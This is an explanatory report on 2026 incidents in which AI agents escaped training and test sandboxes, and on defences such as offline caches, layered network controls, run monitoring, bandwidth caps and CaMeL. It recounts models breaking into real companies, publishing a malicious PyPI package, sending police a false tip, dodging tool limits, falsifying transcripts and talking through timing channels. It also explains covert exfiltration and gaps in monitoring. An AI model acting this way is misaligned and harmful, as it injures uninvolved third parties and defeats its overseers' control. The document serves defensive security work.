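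The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations, having paused the riskiest cyber tests in response to the incident. The institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring, and revised the design of its tests and their environments. In its incident report, it also committed to justifying internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, so the July test was an exception that it had failed to reconsider as models improved. It has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it had missed.

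### Agents whose job is to create servers

Some agents can't do their work under a ban on new servers. A company may want an operations agent to add machines when its site is busy, replace one that has crashed or set up a temporary copy of the site for testing. If a person has to approve every machine, the site could be down for an hour at night while the agent waits for approval.

Templates and quotas can solve much of this problem. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example lets its agent add web servers during a sale. The agent can only request copies of a template that staff have written, which sets the software image, size, region and network rules, and deletes each server after two days. Visitors reach these servers through a load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic and that only staff can reconfigure. A quota allows ten of the servers at a time. If each costs $0.20 an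 hour, a confused or hijacked agent can add at most $48 a day to the bill, and none of the servers can accept a direct connection from a stranger.

The template has to specify the credentials that a new server receives, or the agent might create a machine with more access than it has itself. The agent can propose changes to the template, as it would with any other code, but it must not be able to make them without a person's approval.

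This answers the objection for routine work, which is most of what such an agent does. It is less convincing in an emergency, because if the shop's usual region fails, the template that confines servers to that region also prevents the agent from moving the site elsewhere. Staff can prepare a second template, but they won't foresee every failure, so someone still has to be on call. A business that loses thousands of dollars a minute when its site is down may reasonably accept wider limits than a small shop.

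Quotas also don't control what the agent does with the servers it is allowed to have. The Alibaba agent did its mining on machines its operator had already provided, so a limit on new servers would have made no difference. The shop's ten servers therefore need the same outgoing allowlist as the agent's own sandbox, and someone should investigate if all ten are running at full capacity on a night with no customers.

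## OpenAI and Anthropic take training and testing off the live internet

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model got online and broke into a real organisation's systems.

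### Three break-ins from tests that should have been offline

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but neither company knew that the machines were online. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore didn't need to exploit a flaw to reach the internet.

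Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real website's domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but carried on.

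Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the PyPI package. It had found setup instructions for a made-up company's developers, which named a Python package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the company's simulated machines to install it. PyPI required an email address, and the model failed to get a phone number, then failed to get the money to pay for one, before it found an email provider it could use.

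The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. When scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

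In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It had found a fourth case by September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner.

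In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it later added two alignment problems to its explanation, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view fits the transcripts better, because the wrong network setting that let Opus 4.7 reach a real company doesn't explain why the model continued once it knew the company was real.

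### How an operator can believe in a boundary that isn't there

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the misconfiguration was in the partner's environment. When one company writes the prompt and another runs the machines, each can easily assume the other has checked the network.

A connection left open by mistake is also much harder to notice than one blocked by mistake, because a task fails and somebody investigates when a site it needs is blocked, while every task still runs when the internet is left open. Anthropic's prompt probably made the mistake even harder to notice. An agent that believes it is offline has little reason to try connecting, and its transcript then looks the same as it would if it really were offline. An agent that did connect assumed that what it found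 was part of the simulation, so it had no reason to report it.

Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The victims hadn't raised an alarm either, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incident dates from April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

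Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and watching the logs during the tests, would have exposed the problem sooner. Before each run, a simple script can try a few connections that should fail, such as looking up an outside domain name, connecting directly to an outside address and sending a request through each permitted service. If any of them succeeds, the run doesn't start. The script has to run in the agent's own container, because a check from anywhere else tests a different set of rules. It should run again during long tests, in case someone changes a setting.

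Anthropic thinks Claude might have acted differently around real systems if it had been told in its prompt that it had internet access. An operator who isn't sure whether an agent has access could tell it that it should be offline and must stop and report if it finds a connection. This would give the agent a reason to reveal the connection, although it wouldn't close it.

### Anthropic's October report

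Anthropic then widened its search from hacking tests to evaluations in which Claude was meant to use the web. It published the results on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describe cases that fall into four categories:

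- Exploiting flaws in websites. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run the calculation itself.
- Submitting real forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.
- Getting data without paying for it. Mythos 5 used access tokens from a local government's property map to query the server behind the map.
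- Getting around limits on its own tools. Several models used an outside service to evade a limit that Anthropic places on some of its web-fetching tools.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was asked to produce examples of things a user might do on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in or share personal information, but didn't forbid submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, a delay the police department called "unacceptable".

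Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal and much less serious than that of the earlier break-ins. This seems right for the cases it has described, although the harm in Philadelphia was small because the recipient's spam filter worked.

The models had permission to use the live web, so no boundary had failed. A domain filter would have helped little, because the university and police department sites were legitimate for a browsing agent to visit. Blocking the HTTP methods that submit data would have stopped some of the form submissions, but many sites also use those methods for searches.

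Anthropic instead disabled live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. According to the Tribune, the updated tools blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them. Blocking these cases is a useful minimum, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like. It is also removing or fixing training tasks that reward a model for working around restrictions on its tools, which addresses the problem closer to its cause.

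The cutoff applies to evaluations, so it does not cover some of the activity in the report. For example, it would not have prevented Mythos 5 from getting into a state agency's database without paying the fee, which happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for ordinary internal work.

### What OpenAI required from August

OpenAI had begun restricting its research systems earlier, right after the July incident, when it paused all frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, sets out the new requirements, and the company's technical report on the incident adds detail.

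OpenAI now requires model-written code that it considers high-risk or untrusted to run in a sandbox built on a virtual machine. The isolation requirement also covers software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output, which would include a program that opens an agent's files to grade them.

Each of these workloads has two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. If an agent takes over its sandbox and disables the first layer, the second should still block its connections. The second layer adds little if both can fail together, for example because administrators copied the same faulty allowlist into both or because one stolen password can change both.

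Two layers don't help when both allow the route an agent uses, such as July's package mirror. So OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact.

A workload must also be unable to change its own network restrictions. In a cloud data centre, a network rule is a setting that a program with the right credentials can change with a single request, so an agent that obtained those credentials could open a connection without attacking the firewall. OpenAI now enforces the rules at gateways and independent firewalls, with further controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from editing the rules or creating a new route out.

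High-risk workloads are not allowed any internet access, either directly or through another system, except for a cached service. In August, OpenAI still let other research workloads fetch live pages through that service in approved cases.

### What it costs to watch every run

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors every use with tools of Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models, not counting the compute used to update their weights. The figure varies a lot between workloads.

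NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring OpenAI pays for, based on an account OpenAI published on 29 October. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI passes whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, to an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. OpenAI refers serious cases to a person.

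OpenAI sends activity from its frontier training runs straight to the AI reviewer, skipping the classifiers because they are so sensitive. This costs more but gives the most important runs closer attention. The reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent could work for a long time within one turn before the reviewer checks it, so OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

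OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and held back its largest planned run. As of 18 August, many Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments.

### The September incident

On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot because OpenAI had not sufficiently restricted DNS. Its task was to identify a blog post's author from clues, and its search tool had returned nothing helpful, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

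The new monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The system should have stopped the run automatically at that stage but didn't, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

Almost nine-tenths of the time between the agent's first outside contact and the end of the run passed after a person had started investigating. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applied, staff took about five times as long as it allows. They still acted faster than on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs.

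Business Today also reports that when OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left time for a slow response, but an agent that needed only an hour to do damage would have finished before anybody cancelled the run.

OpenAI restricted lookups to approved domains and record types and added blocks at two independent layers. It will not resume training that model. It also paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models.

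### The offline environment of October

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it trains its frontier models and runs most of its evaluations without live internet access. The models instead use what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of web content that it has copied and indexed in advance. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says the September agent found a way out of this offline world, so at least part of it was already in use by then.

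For an agent, using an offline web cache is much like using the ordinary web. The agent enters a query, and a search program looks it up in an index of stored pages. When the agent opens a result, the cache returns its stored copy. The agent can't open a page that hasn't been stored, because a purely offline cache doesn't connect to live sites. This also prevents the agent from uploading data through the cache, as agents did in May when they used OpenAI's earlier cache, which fetched live content, to upload data to Hugging Face.

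Agents keep their browsers, tools for operating a computer and environments for running code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. *OpenAI ha deciso di addestrare i modelli di frontiera senza Internet* (2026) explains that they may also communicate with other agents, but only through channels OpenAI has authorised. This restriction is a direct response to the message boards of May and July.

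Each agent works with these tools in a restricted container inside a small virtual machine. Identity controls limit which services it can log in to, and traffic filters and network segmentation limit which machines it can contact. A monitoring system stops a run when it detects dangerous activity.

OpenAI still needs some outside connections to operate and monitor its experiments, and considers completely isolating the environment unfeasible for now, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The environment's safety therefore depends on whether an agent can take over a service with an outside connection, as agents did with the package mirror.

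### Attacking the boundary to test it

OpenAI tested its defenses with teams of its own agents, running on the models with the strongest hacking abilities. It gave them isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with source code and configuration details. The agents had to try to contact an outside server, cross an internal security boundary or pass information between environments that should be separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

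Giving the agents the source code makes the test harder for the defence than a real escape attempt would usually be. These agents could read how the whole system fitted together, which an agent in training has to work out as it goes. If they missed a weakness, an agent in training is less likely to find it by accident.

According to Diario TI, unknown software flaws and wrong settings let the agents escape from virtual machines, move between systems and reach the live internet through internal services that still had outside connections. The agents also communicated between separate virtual machines through processor timing. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, tightened its network rules and contributed patches to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and several sandboxing tools.

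One flaw was in Brotli, a compression library that many web programs use. Its developers had fixed the error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they released one after OpenAI's disclosure. An operator who had installed every official update would still have run the vulnerable version for about eight months.

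OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, partly on the basis of test results. In a carefully worded statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the tests found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without being detected by its monitoring. Agents did find routes out in these tests, but OpenAI claims each was either difficult to use or visible to the monitoring.

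That makes the monitoring part of the boundary, and outside researchers have found weaknesses in it. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. The assurance also does not cover flaws that affected only research systems, where training takes place.

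Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This is encouraging, but it could mean either that the environment has few flaws left or that these models have found most of the flaws they can find. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about today. It has reserved computing power to continue the attacks and uses the results in its safety cases, the structured arguments that it is safe enough to proceed with a training run.

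OpenAI's draft guidelines from 29 September call for attack tests on every service a model could reach during training, including the web cache. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, a sensible precaution after agents falsified some of their transcripts in July. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation.

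OpenAI's agents attacked copies, so their tests could miss a wrong setting that existed only in the original. Anthropic's models got online because the real environment differed from the one everybody thought they had. A developer therefore needs to run the easy check from inside each live container, to catch wrong settings, as well as the more laborious attack campaign against the copy, to catch flaws that nobody would think to write a check for.

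### The price of an offline web

A stored page doesn't change after it is copied, so its answer to a question about train fares or a software library released last week may be wrong or missing. The page's age hardly matters for a question about medieval history. Training can use fairly outdated pages because its purpose is to teach the model how to search, and the model can learn that from old pages as long as the grader's answers date from the same time.

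Missing pages are a bigger problem, because agents that get stuck tend to look for workarounds. The agent in the September incident turned to an outside chatbot after its search tool failed. An offline cache will have many more gaps than the live web, so developers need to check that each task can be solved using the stored pages alone.

Other tasks need a service that responds. An agent can't learn to book a table from a saved copy of a restaurant's home page. OpenAI also uses simulated online environments, in which a model can fill in a form or operate an application without affecting anyone. But engineers have to build and maintain every simulation, and a simulated shop is likely to have fewer broken buttons and unexpected pop-ups than a real online shop.

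The engineering burden is also a common objection to taking AI development offline. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams to wherever the data centres are, such as Iowa. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the overhead for a company that did it alone.

Adler was objecting to air-gapping, the physical separation of a data centre from outside networks, as *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes. OpenAI's less drastic approach keeps some operational connections so that its researchers can still work remotely, and it accepts the remaining risk from those connections. Adler's objection helps explain why OpenAI didn't go as far as air-gapping, but it isn't a strong argument against an offline cache.

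An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need access to many different tools and resources. Each change could reopen a connection by mistake, though the engineer thought the problem could be solved. OpenAI was not the only company to restrict access, since Anthropic had restricted its evaluations two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but a competitor that keeps training on the live web avoids all these difficulties.

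### Whether offline training prepares agents for the live web

Much of what an agent learns from stored pages should carry over to the live web, because reading a page, judging a source and rewording a failed search take the same skills on both. A cache also has an advantage for reinforcement learning, which compares many attempts at the same task. On the live web, a site might change or go down between two attempts, and one attempt could then score higher by luck.

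An agent trained offline may not learn that its actions have consequences. In an offline world, forms never reach a recipient and purchases cost no money. If the grader checks only whether the agent finished its task, the agent may learn to submit forms freely. Haiku 4.5 did roughly this on the live web when it submitted a form, expecting another confirmation page.

Mythos 5 is a more worrying precedent because it convinced itself, on flimsy evidence, that the real PyPI was a simulation. A model trained entirely in simulations would have better grounds for the same belief. Developers can counter this by penalising out-of-bounds actions in the offline world as heavily as they would real ones, so that a model gains nothing by deciding that its surroundings are fake. To test whether this works, they could give this training to only one of two copies of an agent and compare how often each oversteps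 its instructions on a few live sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

Evaluations are also less informative offline, because a test on stored pages can't show how an agent treats real strangers. Anthropic discovered its October cases only because the models had been online. In its July disclosure, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to testing against the risk. For most purposes the risk now seems too high, since the people who received the false forms and malicious packages never agreed to be part of a test.

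### The conditions for going back online

Both companies describe their restrictions as temporary. OpenAI will keep training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't specified what those improvements would be. Anthropic will keep its internal evaluations off the live internet until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

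Neither condition contains a number, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a company had met it or had dropped the restrictions because they were burdensome. The events of 2026 suggest some measures that would be easy to state. A company could require that staff stop a run within 30 minutes in unannounced drills, that an outside evaluator confirm its fixes, and that a new, stronger model fail to escape the environment within a fixed number of attempts.

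When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November, its frontier training still had no live internet access, and teams of its strongest models were continuously attacking the environment. The company had also dealt with the failure that prolonged the September incident. According to the same post, a system called Control Room can halt further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. Control Room doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to stop a workload.

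The offline rule covers the research stage. After that, OpenAI's employees start using a model for their own work and can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for signs such as sensitive data going to an unauthorised destination. An agent may therefore first reach the live web when it also has access to OpenAI's private code and messages, a combination Willison warns about in his "lethal trifecta".

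## What can still leak when the agent runs its own code, and how it is limited

Even a flawless network boundary leaves some ways for data to get out, because an agent has to hand over its results and usually shares machines with other programs. Lampson described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer runs a tax program that a stranger wrote. The operating system can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program needs the customer's income figures to do its job. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing those figures to the stranger. Lampson noted that wrong answers are evidence that a program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

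He sorted the possible leaks into three categories. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce anyway. His example is the bill, because the author gets a copy and the program could hide a little information in the amount. Storage channels are places where the program can change something that an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Covert channels are things that nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole computer. (Security engineers now often call storage channels covert too.)

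Lampson also proposed rules for confining a program. The program must keep no memory between uses, or it could save the customer's data and hand it over when its author next ran it. Any program it calls that the customer doesn't trust must be confined in the same way. OpenAI's package mirror broke both rules in July 2026, because it gave the agents a shared memory and had the internet connection they lacked.

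Unlike the tax program, whose author is waiting for the data and knows how to decode it, an agent acting on its own initiative usually has nobody outside who would understand an encoded message. The subtler channels therefore matter most when an attacker has planted an instruction or a malicious package, or when several agents cooperate.

### Why inspection misses encoded data

Many companies scan outgoing traffic for text that looks like a password, an access key or a card number. This catches accidental leaks but does little against a program that can rewrite the data first, because the scanner would have to recognise every rewriting that a receiver could reverse. Nor can the scanner block all data it can't decode, because many harmless compressed files look as random as well-encrypted data.

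The sender may not need an unusual message, because choosing among N acceptable messages can convey up to log₂ N bits. An agent that may open any of 1,024 documentation pages can convey up to 10 bits with each request. A 40-byte access key contains 320 bits, so 32 requests could be enough. Someone who read every request would find nothing wrong, because the information is in the choice of pages. Lampson similarly pointed out that if a program has any effect on a computer's speed, however small, a suitable code can use that effect to send information reliably.

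A scanner also has to be placed where the traffic passes. The Hacker News' *ShadowLeak Zero-Click Flaw Leaks Gmail Data via OpenAI ChatGPT Deep Research Agent* (2025) describes a since-fixed flaw that could have leaked private email from OpenAI's servers, where the customer's security tools couldn't inspect the traffic.

Lampson's full remedy, which he called masking, is to let the customer decide what goes into each channel. For the bill, the customer works out the price from a published list, and the program can refuse the job but can't change the amount. An operator could do the same for web pages by giving every agent the same fixed set, whatever it asks for. The requests would then carry no information out, but the agent couldn't look up anything the operator hadn't foreseen. Lampson expected that masking could take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a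 less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

### The paths that remain

A default-deny proxy leaves six kinds of path, each with its own defence.

| Path | Main defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sites that accept uploads | A decrypting proxy that allows only reading | The agent can't submit its own work there |
| Requests whose wording carries data | Stored copies inside the boundary | Old or missing pages |
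| Support services such as DNS and logging | Narrow rules for each service, with no route onward | Every service needs its own rules and tests |
| Outputs that people or later programs carry out | Review, and equal limits on whatever runs the output | Reviewers' time |
| State shared between tasks | A fresh environment for each task | Repeated setup, and no reuse of earlier work |
| Hardware timing | Separate machines for tasks that must not communicate | Hardware that sits idle |

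Uploads and requests are legitimate channels in Lampson's sense. The defences against leaks through them work well for tasks that only need to read, but an agent that proposes code changes on GitHub has to upload something. The operator can limit such leaks by allowing uploads to only one repository, so that a stranger would need access to that repository to collect the data.

Among the support services, logging can leak because log entries may contain text from the agent's programs and are sent out of the sandbox to another system. Logs should therefore go one way, to a store that the agent can't read and that forwards nothing to the internet. DNS can't be one-way because a lookup needs an answer. The limits OpenAI put on lookups after the September incident allow fewer different messages, so each one can carry less information.

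The agent's output is harder to restrict, because producing it is the agent's purpose. In the bug-fixing example, the agent may have no internet access, but its code change will later run on the shop's live site, with the site's connections and data. A reviewer should check the change for new outgoing requests but could miss a well-disguised one, so the live site needs its own allowlist. An agent's output can also lead a person to make the connection, by opening a link in a document or running a command the agent recommended.

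Lampson's rule against memory is the best defence against state shared between tasks. To follow it, the operator discards each environment when its task ends and makes any shared storage read-only. Packages must then be reinstalled for each task unless the starting image includes them. The rule also conflicts with long-term memory, a feature many users want, because an agent with such memory can carry private data from a task where it was allowed to read them into one where it has internet access.

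Two programs on one processor can communicate through timing because they compete for the same components, so each can affect how fast the other runs. Engadget reported that in October 2026 OpenAI's red-teaming agents communicated this way across separate virtual machines, and that OpenAI responded with monitoring checks for models that try to collaborate. Such a channel normally reaches only other programs on the same machine, so a second program with wider network access would have to send the data out. Lampson suggested slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity to hide its effect. For most coding work, the risk is too small to justify these measures. They make more sense in a laboratory that runs thousands of capable agents side by side and needs to keep them apart.

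The table can't be complete. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and today's data centres are far more complex than the computers he wrote about. So it is useful to know how much damage an undiscovered channel could do.

### How long a leak takes

The minimum time to leak a secret is its size divided by the rate of the channel:

T = S / R

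S is the size in bits and R is the channel's maximum rate in bits per second. A 40-byte key contains 320 bits, so leaking it at 1 bit per second takes 320 seconds, or a little over five minutes. A 1-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Leaking it at 1 megabit per second, a million times faster, takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

| Secret | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
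|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | 40 bytes | 320 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Small code repository | 10 megabytes | 2.5 years | 80 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | About 250,000 years | 93 days |

A rate limit can therefore protect a large file but does little to protect a short secret. For the key to take as long to leak as the weights do at 1 megabit per second, the operator would have to limit the channel to one bit every seven hours. The code repository may be the hardest case for an AI company, because a description of a valuable training method could fit in a few megabytes.

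The weights are less safe than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, S should be the size of the smallest version that is still useful to a thief, and a copy that stores each weight at a quarter of the original precision would take only 23 days to leak. Second, R should be the combined rate of every route out, and ten channels of 1 megabit per second can together carry the full file in a little over nine days. Noise makes the weights safer, because it lowers the rate at which a message gets through correctly.

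### Anthropic's cap on traffic from systems that hold weights

Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic in this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It adopted them as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. They are partly meant to prevent the theft of model weights, which would let the thief run the model without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Most follow established practice, but Anthropic considers its cap on outgoing bandwidth more experimental.

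The cap limits how fast data can leave the secure environments where the weights are. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that this helps the defender because the weights are so large. Sending them out quickly causes unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block, while staying under the limit takes so long that somebody may notice the break-in by other means. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected eventually to set limits low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network.

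How well this works depends on how quickly the company detects a theft, because the amount that gets out is the rate multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. The UK AI Security Institute's agents went unnoticed for up to three days in July 2026. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could take about 32 gigabytes in three days, or 3% of the terabyte in the example. That is far too little for a working copy of the large model, but it could be enough for a complete copy of a small one.

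Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. The company does report that setting limits required it to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Even a fairly loose limit could be worth having for this reason.

A tight cap on outgoing data is difficult to keep when a data centre also serves customers. Suppose it produces a million tokens of text per second for them, at about 4 bytes each. That is 32 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in about three days. The company can't slow its customers' answers to 1 megabit per second, so it needs to send those answers by a separate route, with some assurance that the route carries nothing else. If a thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of that text, sending a terabyte would take about 290 days,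 so this route may matter less than the machines' other connections.

A bandwidth cap also protects only the copies of the model weights stored behind it. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers they run on. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 requires outside partners to have equivalent security and lists many controls, including separate storage, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not a bandwidth cap. The partners may have one anyway, but the criticism is fair as long as outsiders can't tell whether they do.

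The ASL-3 safeguards mainly address human attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. Anthropic excluded state attackers who specifically target it, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. An AI agent working on those systems would have much the same access as such an employee. By February 2026, Anthropic's risk report also assessed self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights. A traffic cap is useful because it slows the copying whether a person or a model is sending the weights.

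Anthropic adopted these safeguards under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then issued a new edition of the policy in February 2026 and revised it twice in April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still includes preventing the theft of its models as one of its security goals. In 2025 Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, with the cap as a step in that direction. An air gap would remove the network route altogether, but customers couldn't use a model on such a network over the internet.

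### Keys that expire before they are useful

A rate limit can't protect a short secret, so the operator has to control which secrets the agent can read. Credential injection keeps a key out of the agent's environment. If a program has to hold the key, the operator can make it expire quickly. For example, if the only way out is a covert channel of 1 bit per second, a 40-byte key that lasts four minutes expires when only three-quarters of it has leaked.

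Most leaks are much faster than this. A single web request can carry the whole key, leaving the thief nearly four minutes to use it, which is plenty for an automated attack. The key should therefore also have only the permissions that the task needs.

Short-lived keys need a service that issues replacements, and this service becomes a target. An agent that gets it to issue a broader key gains more access than it would by stealing an existing one. The service should therefore set each key's permissions based on a record of the agent's task, not on the agent's request. Long tasks may also fail if a key expires during a large upload. Anthropic limits its employees' access to model weights in a similar way. They must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically.

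This approach works for credentials because a company can replace them, but a customer's medical history stays sensitive for decades. If an agent needs such data, the operator has to control where the data can go.

### Tracking data with CaMeL

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label before the data reaches a place where it could do harm. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976. A label can record confidentiality (who may see the data) or integrity (whether the source is trustworthy). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label, so a summary of one public and one secret document is secret.

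CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this to agents. It follows a pattern Willison proposed earlier that uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program step by step, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

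Suppose the online shop asks its agent to answer the latest complaint about a late parcel by emailing the delivery date. The privileged model might write this program:

```
complaint = read_latest_complaint()
order     = quarantined_model("Find the order number", complaint)
date      = look_up_delivery_date(order)
send_email(complaint.sender, date)
```

If the complaint contains a planted instruction to send out every customer's address, the instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that looks up addresses. The attacker can still influence the values in the program, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return another customer's order number. The interpreter tracks which order the delivery date came from, so a policy that allows delivery dates to go only to the person who placed the order can block the email.

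AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's result on it as stopping nearly all injection attacks, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also describes CaMeL as much more secure on AgentDojo than filtering the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after that text. The benchmark contains only certain attacks, but CaMeL's design also protects against injected tool calls, because a planted instruction can't add a step to a program that the privileged model has already written.

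The same separation makes the agent less useful for some tasks. The privileged model has to plan without reading the data, which is easy for the parcel email but hard for a request like "do whatever the bug report suggests". A person would read the report and then decide what to do next. CaMeL has to either plan for the possibilities in advance or rule out new actions based on the report.

### When agents pass data to each other

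CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail in a group of agents. They built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinating agent could ask one agent to read a database and another to send messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications, and planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

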